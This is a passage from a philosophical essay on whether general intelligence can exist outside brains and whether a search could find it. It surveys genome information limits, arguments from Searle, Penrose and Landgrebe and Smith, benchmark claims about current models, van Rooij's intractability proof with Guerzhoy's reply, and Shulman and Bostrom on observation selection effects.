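The human genome offers a rough limit on how much information a brain's design inherits. It has about 3 × 10^9 letters, each of which can be one of four, so it holds at most

3 × 10^9 × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits

or about 750 megabytes. The limit is generous. Much of the genome has no known role in building a brain, and many different genomes work. Two people typically differ at around three million positions. If each of those positions can have either person's letter without harm, there are 2^3,000,000 ≈ 10^900,000 working genomes, and every one of them produces a human brain.

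Among DNA sequences of this length, f is at least 2^(−6 × 10^9), or about 10^(−1.8 × 10^9), but only because a single success makes the fraction at least 1/N. This bound applies to genomes that human cells read in a human body. It doesn't carry over to arrangements of 1.4 kilograms of atoms, most of which contain no cells.

A genome does nothing without molecular machinery to read it. The fertilised egg already contains that machinery, along with membranes and other structures that the embryo inherits directly. A short stretch of DNA can have a large effect because the system that reads it carries out most of the steps, as with the imaginary Avida instruction that copies a whole program.

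Development adds structure that the genome doesn't encode. An adult brain has roughly 10^14 connections between nerve cells, more than 16,000 for every bit in the genome, so the genome can't specify each one separately. Cells grow, move and connect according to general rules, and the result depends on the chemical signals around them and on the activity of other cells.

Finally, the figure of 6 × 10^9 bits omits experience. A person who can solve problems in law or chemistry has spent years learning from other people, and none of what they learned was in their DNA. The figure is therefore an upper limit on what a genome can contribute to a brain, not an estimate of how many bits it would take to specify an intelligent machine from scratch.

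## Whether general intelligence is confined to brains

A sceptic can accept any estimate of how many configurations are intelligent and still hold that they are all brains. If the sceptic is right, premise 4, that brains are only a small part of what f covers, is false. Answering the sceptic requires a reason to think that something other than a brain could do what brains do, or an example of something that does.

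Whether general intelligence is confined to brains depends partly on what counts as a brain. In the ordinary sense, a brain is an organ made of living nerve cells, so a silicon device that copied one cell by cell would not be a brain. The device would count if "brain" meant anything organised like one, but a sceptic who switches to that meaning has already admitted that intelligence doesn't need living cells.

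### The same capacity in different creatures

Putnam argued for multiple realizability in a 1967 paper, "Psychological Predicates", which attacked the theory that each mental state is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. If pain were such a state, every creature in pain would have to be in it, including mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any aliens. Putnam thought this very unlikely. He proposed instead that pain is a functional state, defined by what causes it and what it leads to. He added that a single clear case, such as hunger having one chemical basis in mammals and another in octopuses, would refute the brain-state theory.

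The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro think that real examples of multiple realization are rarer than Putnam's followers assume. In Shapiro's illustration, a corkscrew with one lever and a corkscrew with two wings are different ways of being a corkscrew, because they pull the cork by different mechanisms. Making the same corkscrew in aluminium instead of steel doesn't produce another way, since both metals contribute the same thing, stiffness. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Polger and Shapiro apply a stricter version of this test to brains. One of their cases is an experiment in which surgeons rerouted nerves from ferrets' eyes to a brain region that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see with it to some extent, but the region had developed some of the structure of a normal visual area, so it may have been processing vision in the usual way.

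Polger and Shapiro's test distinguishes differences in design from mere differences in material. A silicon copy of a brain might be like a corkscrew remade in aluminium, with the same design in a new material. It would still be an intelligent object that isn't a brain. Their criticism therefore concerns how many kinds of intelligence there are, and they don't claim that a second kind is impossible.

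Octopuses and birds are the best natural evidence that intelligence can arise in differently organized nervous systems. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans probably lived more than 550 million years ago and had at most a very simple nervous system. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, more than half of them in its arms, and can open jars and find its way through mazes. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago. Birds lack the six-layered cortex of mammals, yet New Caledonian crows make hooked tools out of twigs.

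But none of these animals would meet a standard set at the level of a typical human adult, and all of them think with neurons. Their neurons use similar electrical channels and many of the same chemical messengers, which they inherited from shared ancestors. Octopuses and crows therefore show that problem-solving doesn't require a human-like brain layout, but not whether it requires neurons. Some evidence also suggests that few layouts work. An octopus brain area important for memory has a circuit layout similar to that of the mammalian hippocampus, although the two evolved separately.

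### Replacing neurons one at a time

A thought experiment extends the evidence beyond nerve cells. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described a version in 1980, and it goes like this:

1. A neuron receives signals from other cells, and the signals it sends depend on what it receives and on its own state.
2. Engineers build a device that would send the same signals as one of your neurons in every situation, and a surgeon swaps it in.
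3. The neighbouring cells receive what they would have received anyway, so they carry on as before, and so do you.
4. The surgeon repeats the swap about 86 billion times, until you have no neurons left.
5. No swap changed your behaviour, so you can still solve every problem that you could solve at the start.

Philosophers mostly use this story to ask whether your consciousness would survive. Searle thought it might shrink to nothing while your body went on behaving normally. But even then, the result would be an object without neurons that could learn and solve problems as well as you can.

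Small faults needn't undermine the argument. If one device in a million failed completely, the brain would lose 86,000 neurons, and people recover from strokes that kill far more. A fault that all the devices shared would be more serious. If every device sent its signals slightly late, the whole brain might stop working.

The second step is the most doubtful. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* cites a 2022 argument by the philosopher Rosa Cao that only biological material can perform the functions that various mental properties require. Besides passing signals, neurons grow new connections and prune old ones, and some release nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses through the membranes of nearby cells. Perhaps only a cell could do all this in the space a cell occupies.

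Cao's argument applies to intelligence as well as consciousness, since a missing function could affect behaviour. But it would rule out intelligent non-brains only if intelligence needed every one of these functions and nothing else could do the same work. Perfect replacement is a stricter standard than intelligence seems to require, since two people whose brains differ in billions of details can both learn to drive.

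### Emulating a whole brain

In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), David Chalmers argues from emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. This avoids the problem of fitting devices into a living brain. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it "before long", by which he means within centuries, and that if they do, there will be AI. He concludes that there will be AI within that time unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it.

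His second premise is a prediction about engineers, but the combinatorial argument requires only the weaker claim that an emulation is physically possible. Memory, at least, is no obstacle. If describing each of the brain's 10^14 or so connections took 1,000 bits, the total would be 10^17 bits, or about 12.5 petabytes, which is well within the capacity of a large data centre. The required detail could be far greater, but it would have to be more than a billion times greater to reach the number of bits in a brain's weight of water.

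An emulation would run on ordinary chips but would still think the way a brain does. So neuron replacement and emulation both support the claim that something other than a brain could be intelligent, but neither is evidence that a machine could be intelligent by thinking in some other way.

Pelczar ranks theories of mind by how closely they require a system to resemble a brain. The table applies four of them to an emulation and to a machine that would respond as a person does but works quite differently inside.

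| Theory | What a human-like mind requires | Emulation | Different internal workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | The right dispositions to behave | Yes | Yes |
| Input-output functionalism | The right relation between a brain's inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Mainstream functionalism | The detailed organisation of a brain's processing | Yes | No, or doubtful |
| Organicism | Being a biological organism | No | No |

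Pelczar defends a form of input-output functionalism and describes mainstream functionalism as the dominant view. Only organicism, which Pelczar says few people hold, supports the sceptic, and even organicism allows for living things that think without brains.

### Views that tie minds to living matter

Searle's position, which he called biological naturalism, was that biological processes in the brain cause consciousness and understanding, much as processes in the stomach cause digestion. His best-known argument, from 1980, imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules for matching symbols to symbols and passes back sensible answers without understanding any of it. A computer running a program also only matches symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself produce understanding.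 He also argued that simulating a brain needn't produce understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

The computer scientist and philosopher Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, replies that some simulations are the real thing. A computer that composes in the style of Bach has really written music, whether or not the music is good. Problem-solving seems to be similar, since a valid proof from a program that simulates a mathematician is as valid as any other. Searle's argument therefore counts against general intelligence in machines only if intelligence must include conscious understanding as well as the ability to learn and solve problems.

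Searle also allowed that things other than brains could be intelligent. He considered brains machines, and thought it an empirical question whether some other chemistry could produce a mind. He denied only that a program is enough to produce one.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that brains exist to keep bodies alive, and that conscious experience grows out of the brain's constant predictions about bodily states such as heartbeat and blood chemistry. If he is right, consciousness may require being alive. But Seth distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, and accepts that machines could be intelligent without feeling anything.

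The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith emphasises the brain's physical activity, including the slow electrical rhythms that sweep across large groups of cells. A computer can calculate what these rhythms would do, but it doesn't have them. His main concern is also experience. According to Pelczar, he doesn't fully commit to organicism.

Block wrote in 2022 that the systems we know to be sentient all process information mainly by turning electrical signals into chemical ones and back again, and that it would be foolish to assume this doesn't matter. One could say the same about intelligence, since for most of history the only clear examples of it were brains. But if humans, crows and octopuses use neurons because a common ancestor did, they are closer to one observation than to three. They don't show whether intelligence requires neurons or whether neurons were just the first thing that worked.

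The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* compares doubts about machine intelligence to Lord Kelvin's doubts about explaining living things. The comparison is fair to people who think that intelligence is too mysterious for machines, but it does not apply to Searle and Seth, who accept that the brain is entirely physical and disagree about which physical processes matter.

### Penrose and non-computable physics

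The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argues in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that no computer program can match human mathematical understanding. He starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that for any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement the rules can't prove. Penrose then supposes that some program captures everything mathematicians can prove. He reasons that a mathematician could use Gödel's construction to write down a statement the program can't prove and see that it is true, which contradicts the supposition.

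The usual reply is that the mathematician can see this only if she knows the program to be consistent. A program that captured all human mathematical reasoning would be enormously complicated, and she might have no way of knowing. It might even be inconsistent, since mathematicians make mistakes. Rapaport argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of cognition is beyond computers, and that no such proof has won the general acceptance that Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem has. (Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.)

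In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Anthropic's model Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of code long, and two organisations that specialise in checking such proofs certified it within a day. It is now hard to maintain that Gödel's theorem keeps machines out of serious mathematics. The proof doesn't refute Penrose, though, because formal rules can produce any proof that a computer can check, and he never denied that a program could find such proofs.

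Even if Penrose is right, other kinds of matter could be intelligent. He thinks brains use an undiscovered, non-computable process in quantum physics, possibly inside tiny tubes in the neurons. Any object that used the same process might understand mathematics too, though he rules this out for ordinary computers.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further and argue that engineers can never build human-level AI by any means. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the reasoning of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. In outline:

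1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
2. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system, and mathematics can't predict how complex systems behave.
4. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith support the third premise with two features of complex systems. Averaging over time and space loses information about them, and their next state depends on more than the last step or two. They say any approximate model of such a system will drift away from reality exponentially fast, and they compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine.

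Rapaport objects that "can't" could mean either that no known mathematics will suffice or that no possible mathematics will. The argument depends on the second meaning, but most of the evidence in the book supports only the first. Landgrebe and Smith present their result as a mathematical impossibility, like the unsolvability of the halting problem, but offer no proof of that kind. They appeal to the opinions of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg when they consider whether someone might invent new mathematics. Rapaport also notes that a textbook they rely on for their account of complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic.

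He then questions whether AI needs such a good model. A system would have human-level intelligence if it performed somewhere in the human range, and everyone in that range makes mistakes, such as crashing cars or missing puns. An AI could make similar mistakes and still qualify.

The point about exponential drift is weaker than it looks for the same reason. A weather simulation stops matching the real weather after a couple of weeks, but it still produces realistic storms. Likewise, an emulation of your brain might be thinking about lunch within a minute while you were still thinking about work. It would no longer predict your thoughts, but it could still be exactly as intelligent as you are.

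The first premise is also doubtful, since there may be ways to build an intelligent machine without copying a brain. Landgrebe and Smith say that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, but that nobody could collect enough data to train a neural network to respond suitably in any conversation. Companies have since trained networks on vast amounts of text, and many people think that these networks come close to doing so. Rapaport himself disagreed in 2024, writing that such systems only looked as if they understood language, though he saw no proof that computers couldn't do better.

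Landgrebe and Smith's argument about intelligence concerns what engineers can do. It doesn't rule out an intelligent non-brain among the possible configurations of matter. Evolution produced brains without using any mathematical model, so an object can exist even if it is impossible to model.

### Whether current AI is generally intelligent

Some researchers say that an intelligent machine already exists, which would make thought experiments matter less. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026) that current large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained mainly on text, are generally intelligent. They informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but say that we can recognise clear cases, such as humans,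 who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. Since we judge other people by what they say and do without looking inside their heads, they argue that we should judge machines the same way, and they think LLMs then do more than we would ask of a person.

They also answer several objections. LLMs don't set their own goals, but neither would an oracle that spoke only when asked a question. LLMs don't have bodies, but people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. LLMs need far more data than children do, but a chess player who takes ten years to become a master is as good as one who takes one. This last reply assumes that intelligence is skill, whereas on Chollet's measure the player who needed only a year would be more intelligent.

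Several philosophers replied in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous post about the article. Daniel Story found the definition of general intelligence slippery. He argued that if it means doing what humans can do, it seems to include controlling a body, and that saying so isn't a bias against machines. Will Conner suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations, and thought the comparison with an oracle didn't answer this. Kenny Easwaran questioned the assumption that humans have general intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026) raises a related objection, that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as if the two terms meant the same thing.

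Tim Maudlin makes a more fundamental objection, that good output doesn't prove intelligence. Like Block, he uses the example of a giant table of replies. He argues that we trust other people's output because we know it comes from a brain like our own, and we have no such knowledge about a computer. He thinks it doesn't matter that the table would be impossibly large, since the example concerns what intelligence means. He is right that it defeats a definition based purely on output. But it doesn't follow that LLMs are unintelligent, and they are far too small to hold such a table. How well they handle problems unlike any in their training is better evidence of whether they are intelligent.

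The ARC Prize foundation, which grew out of Chollet's work on measuring intelligence, publishes a test of this called ARC-AGI-3. A system has to play unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it must explore, work out the aim and plan its moves. People can solve all the games. In July 2026, five months after Chen and colleagues made their claim, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored only 7.78%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. That score would have been a strong reason to doubt the claim.

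OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, did far better in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and this one carries forward only the notes the model saves. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. With that harness and the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels.

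The Standard score is the fair way to compare models from different companies. The higher score is also relevant to whether an intelligent non-brain exists, because a physical configuration includes the memory system as well as the model. Using the harness would be cheating only if it supplied the solutions, and ARC Prize does not describe it doing so.

ARC Prize nevertheless says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about AI, also disputed that Astra was AGI.

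Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Both also run companies that profit from the claim.

By late November, three newer models had posted higher scores on ARC-AGI-3, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These scores aren't comparable with Astra's 62.7%, because GPT-6 has 99.95% on the same list.

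The proof of the Riemann hypothesis renewed the argument. Elon Musk said that it showed superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there were still no cars that could drive themselves everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and no robots that could match an eight-year-old. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes a user who answered that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. LeCun has identified a real gap, but whether it means the machines lack general intelligence depends on whether general intelligence includes physical skill. Story raised the same question about Chen and colleagues' definition.

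### What one agreed case would establish

If everyone agreed that one machine was generally intelligent, they could conclude, without knowing N, f or b, that the number of intelligent non-brains, N × (f − b), is at least one.

If you think there is a 60% chance that some existing machine meets your standard for general intelligence, you should be at least 60% confident that something other than a brain can be generally intelligent, and probably more, since a later machine or a brain emulation might succeed where existing machines fail. To put the probability near zero, you would have to be almost certain both that every existing machine falls short and that only brains can have whatever is missing. The second claim is hard to defend without identifying what is missing. Searle and Seth identify it as consciousness or understanding, but a problem-solver may not need either.

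An agreed case of general intelligence outside brains would settle much less about how many kinds of intelligence there are. A million copies of one model would all have the same design. GPT, Claude and Gemini might not be three kinds either, since all of them are large neural networks that learned from enormous amounts of human writing and run on similar chips. They aren't brains, but learning from human writing makes them less independent of brains than an alien would be. In Avida, researchers found both types of eight-instruction self-replicator by testing every possible program of that length, but nobody can test every arrangement of matter to find all the kinds of intelligence.

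## Whether an intelligent configuration can be found

A configuration can be possible without any feasible process ever arriving at it. A blind search picks configurations at random and makes no use of its failures. Its chance of success depends on the fraction f, whatever the count N × f may be. If it makes T tries, and T × f is far below one, the chance of at least one success is about T × f. With Axe's estimate for working enzymes, f = 10^−77, and 10^40 tries, the chance is

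10^40 × 10^−77 = 10^−37

At that fraction there are still about 10^118 working chains of 150 amino acids. A blind search would almost certainly miss all of them, so a large number of working chains doesn't mean that a search will find one.

A small fraction doesn't show that a search will fail, either. A lock with 20 dials has one working setting in 10^20. A thief who guessed at random a billion times a second would need about 3,000 years on average. If the lock is badly made and each dial clicks at the right number, the thief can set the dials one at a time, in at most 20 × 10 = 200 tries. N, f and the count are the same for both locks. They differ only in whether a partly correct setting gives the thief any information.

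### Levinthal's puzzle and guided search

In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal described a similar puzzle about proteins. A new chain of amino acids has to fold into a particular shape before it can function. A chain of 100 links that can each take three positions has 3^100 ≈ 5 × 10^47 possible shapes. Trying 10^13 of them per second would take about 10^27 years, yet many small proteins fold in less than a second.

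Levinthal concluded that protein chains can fold because they don't search at random. Some parts settle into stable arrangements early and limit what the rest can do. In 1992 Robert Zwanzig and colleagues showed in a simple model that a small energy penalty for each wrongly placed link cuts the folding time to something realistic. With the penalty, a link can still slip out of its correct position, but it spends more time in that position than it would by chance.

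Natural selection can shorten a search in the same way. Suppose a better protein requires ten changes, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring on any try. The chance of all ten occurring on the same try is one in 10^40. If selection keeps each change once it appears, finding all ten takes an average of 10 × 10,000 = 100,000 tries. But this works only if each change helps by itself, or at least does little harm until the next one occurs.

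Selection can exploit the fact that working designs often resemble one another, as many of Avida's self-replicators do.

Engineers rely on a similar pattern when they train neural networks by gradient descent. At each step, a computer works out whether raising each parameter slightly would increase or reduce the network's errors. It then changes all the parameters slightly in the directions that reduce the errors. Scherlis and Belrose estimated that random starting values would almost never match the trained Pythia 31M, but gradient descent reached it in well under a million steps.

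Neither method helps when near misses look the same as complete failures. A good password system doesn't reveal that 19 of the 20 characters were right, so an intruder can't use a near miss to improve the next guess. Whether a search for intelligence is more like picking the clicking lock or guessing the password depends on how the successes and partial successes are arranged in the space, which can't be determined from N or f.

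### Gelernter's argument against Darwinism

In *Giving Up Darwin* (2019), the computer scientist David Gelernter used the arithmetic of blind search to argue that natural selection can't explain the origin of new species. In outline, he reasoned as follows:

1. New forms of life need new proteins, and therefore new genes.
2. A random change to a working gene will almost certainly make it worse, so the better place to look for new genes is in stretches of DNA that don't code for anything.
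3. Random changes to a meaningless sequence produce another meaningless sequence, so each mutation amounts to a random draw from the 10^195 chains of 150 amino acids.
4. On Axe's figures, about one chain in 10^74 folds into a stable shape, and one in 10^77 also does something useful.
5. About 10^40 bacteria have ever lived. Even if each one contributed a mutation, the chance that any of them produced a useful new protein is about 10^−37.

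Gelernter took much of this from Stephen Meyer, a leading advocate of intelligent design, although he writes that he can't accept intelligent design as Meyer presents it.

The arithmetic in step 5 is correct, but the result is very sensitive to step 4. At Keefe and Szostak's rate of one in 10^11, which is for the easier task of binding to a molecule, the same 10^40 tries would produce about 10^29 successes. The more serious problem is that steps 2 and 3 treat evolution as a blind search.

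The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this objection in *On two blog posts of Jerry Coyne*. He argued that Gelernter had ignored everything between a single mutation and a completely random sequence. For example, changing five amino acids in a working protein might produce a usefully different one. There are about 1.5 × 10^15 ways to change exactly five amino acids in a chain of 150, so 10^40 tries would be enough to test them all more than 10^24 times.

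A reader who had worked in directed evolution, the breeding of better proteins in a laboratory, commented on the post that even single changes help more often than Gelernter supposed. The reader wrote that testing between 1,000 and 10,000 random mutants is usually enough to find an improvement. A chain of 150 amino acids has only 150 × 19 = 2,850 variants that differ by one amino acid, so a search of this size can cover a large share of them.

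Evolution can also modify a working gene without losing it. Cells sometimes copy a gene by accident, and the spare copy can then change while the original keeps working. Biologists regard this as a major source of new genes.

Evolution can progress even if most mutations are useless or harmful, because selection multiplies the few that help. A physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study gives the example of a million bacteria, a thousand of which have harmful mutations and one of which has a very advantageous one. The descendants of that one can take over in ten or twenty generations. To do so in twenty, their numbers must double relative to the others in every generation. With an advantage of only 1% per generation, the lineage would take about 1,400 generations to reach half the population, if it survived its first few generations. Bacteria can go through that many in a few weeks.

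Aaronson compares Gelernter's reasoning to a mistake amateurs make when trying to prove that certain computing problems are hard. They see an enormous number of possible solutions, can't think of a shortcut, and conclude that there isn't one. He mentions maximum matching, the problem of forming as many compatible pairs as possible. There are about 10^158 ways to assign 100 workers to 100 jobs, but a computer can find the best assignment almost instantly. It starts with any set of compatible pairs and looks for a chain of swaps that adds one more pair, so it needs at most 100 rounds.

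This reply shows that Gelernter hasn't proved his conclusion, but not that evolution had a path to any particular protein. Aaronson agrees that biologists have no general theory that predicts how long natural selection should take to produce a given function. Evidence that such paths exist has to come from biology.

Gelernter's second argument does concern paths. A new body plan requires changes to genes that act early in development, and he argues that such changes are always fatal. He cites an experiment in which Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus looked for every gene needed to set up a fruit fly's body plan. All the mutations they found killed the fly before it could reproduce. But they had looked for mutations that killed embryos and visibly disrupted their structure, so they would have missed small changes in when or where an early gene is active. Those changes are more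 plausible steps towards a new body plan.

### A proof that learning human-like cognition is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a much stronger claim that intelligence is out of reach. They accept that cognition may be a form of computation, in which case a program with human-like behaviour exists, but they claim to prove that no feasible method can find one by learning from data.

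They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has much better conditions than any real one:

- She can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she has time for, with no errors or bias in the data.
- She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- Her program may be of any type that can express at least simple neural networks or logic circuits, up to a maximum size K.
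- Her method only has to succeed with a small probability, and the resulting program only has to be slightly better than chance at behaving like a human.

Each situation s is a string of n binary digits, and each behaviour is a string of m digits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a human might display in situation s. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A for which

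Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

The first term on the right is the chance that a random behaviour would be human-like. The second, ε(n), is the required improvement over guessing, which must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For example, if n is 100, one behaviour in 1,000 is human-like, and ε(n) is 1/n², the program has to be right 0.11% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

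To show that this is hard, van Rooij and colleagues use another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that each pair a string of n digits with a single digit. They are guaranteed that either some efficient program of limited size predicts the single digit perfectly, or no program of that size does more than negligibly better than a coin toss, and they must work out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

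The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method that always solves her learning problem.
2. Give it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each single digit as a behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Repeat the whole process many times, and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method will very probably find one that is noticeably better than chance. If no good program exists, it can't.
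5. So the score of the best program reveals which case is true, and Perfect-vs-Chance has a fast solution.
6. It has no fast solution, so Dr Ingenia's method can't exist.

"Intractable" here means NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that the time needed to solve NP-hard problems grows faster than any fixed power of n, though nobody has proved it. For example, 2^n grows this way, and when n is 100 it is about 10^30, while n³ is a million.

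Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the near future will be "decoys" that may impress in casual tests but will differ greatly from humans in rigorous ones. They add that dividing cognition into parts won't help. If engineers could quickly learn each part and quickly combine them, they would have a fast way to learn the whole, which the theorem rules out.

### Guerzhoy's reply

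The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof doesn't establish this conclusion, because it uses one symbol, D, for two different sources of data. In the informal version of the problem, the data describe what people do, but in the proof they can follow any pattern that a program of limited size can produce. Guerzhoy points out that human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves, for example, have to follow the rules of the game. A method could learn from human data and still fail on the examples in step 2, in which case the contradiction doesn't arise.

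If the data can follow any such pattern, the proof works, but it shows only that no fast method can learn everything. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are too hard to learn from examples.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would lead to a false conclusion. Replacing human-like cognition in the proof with the task of classifying the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, does not change the mathematics. The proof would then imply that learning this task is intractable, but neural networks learned it in 2012.

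Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that ImageNet pictures have a fixed size, whereas their theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex. They regard the range of situations people can deal with as unbounded in principle. But an actual person has a limited memory and lifespan, and the theorem doesn't establish how complex situations must be before the required computation becomes infeasible. NP-hardness also describes the worst cases. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, yet in 2006 researchers found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points.

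Another defence of the proof is that people can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes functions that are too hard to learn. Guerzhoy replies that the learning may be much easier if the data include the intermediate steps, and that the task may be unreasonable if they don't. For example, no machine or other person could learn to predict the messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key, so failing to do so doesn't show that a machine is unintelligent.

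He thinks that any repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns over others. Convolutional networks learn easily from photographs, probably because their structure suits how natural images are organised, and some similar bias might suit human behaviour. He treats this as an obstacle to repairing the proof and doesn't claim that overlooking it was the original error. According to a summary of a talk by van Rooij on the website Neerlandistiek (2024), the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models", which leaves open whether the right assumptions would make learning feasible.

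Guerzhoy's main objection seems to me decisive against the claim of proof. Later work from the same group repeats the conclusion but relies on the original theorem. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning will succeed, and he agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

Even if the theorem were repaired, it would not rule out other ways to reach an intelligent configuration. Dr Ingenia has to reproduce human behaviour from examples of it. Evolution produced brains without such examples, and an intelligent machine need not behave like a human.

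### What evolution's success shows

Philosophers such as Chalmers have argued that if evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers probably can too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that this requires more than the fact that evolution did it. It also requires that doing so was not extraordinarily hard. They describe two possibilities:

- *Non-hard Intelligence*: a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence.
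- *Hard Intelligence*: algorithms for intelligence are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence.

On either hypothesis, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain observers.

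Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and then learn that its number is 10 or lower.

Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of a group of observers, called your reference class. If the class is everyone in the rooms, heads and tails are equally likely before you learn your number. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails. So once you learn that you're in one of those rooms, the probability of heads is 100/101, or about 99%.

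The *Self-Indication Assumption* adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before you learn your number, tails is therefore 100 times as likely as heads. Learning your number exactly cancels this, leaving heads and tails at 50% each.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, our existence favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of about 10^1000, because that hypothesis predicts so many more observers like us. Almost no other evidence could outweigh this. Many people find it suspicious that such a strong conclusion about biology relies on so little biological evidence. The assumption also implies that if you give any positive probability to there being infinitely many observers like you, you should become certain of it.

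Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the fact that we evolved doesn't favour either hypothesis, but other facts about life on Earth can favour one over the other.

### Abilities that evolved more than once

The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence in their own line of ancestors, but not that they will find clever animals on other branches of the tree of life. Shulman and Bostrom therefore give particular weight to octopuses, crows and elephants. A captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

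Complex learning and tool use evolved from simple nervous systems several times, so this part of the evolution of general intelligence was probably not very hard. If it were extremely unlikely, we should expect to see these abilities only in our own lineage.

In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three explanations that remain. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily. A hard step may separate the intelligence of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus from that of a human. Or the common ancestor of all these animals may have had, by extraordinary luck, a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. The last explanation is hard to rule out because all the clever animals inherited their neurons from that ancestor.

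Human-level intelligence evolved only once, but this is weaker evidence for a hard step than it seems. Humans have driven many other species to extinction and occupy the role of dominant tool-user. If the first species to reach this level usually prevents others from following, most civilisations will be alone on their planets even if the step is easy.

### How many hard steps there were

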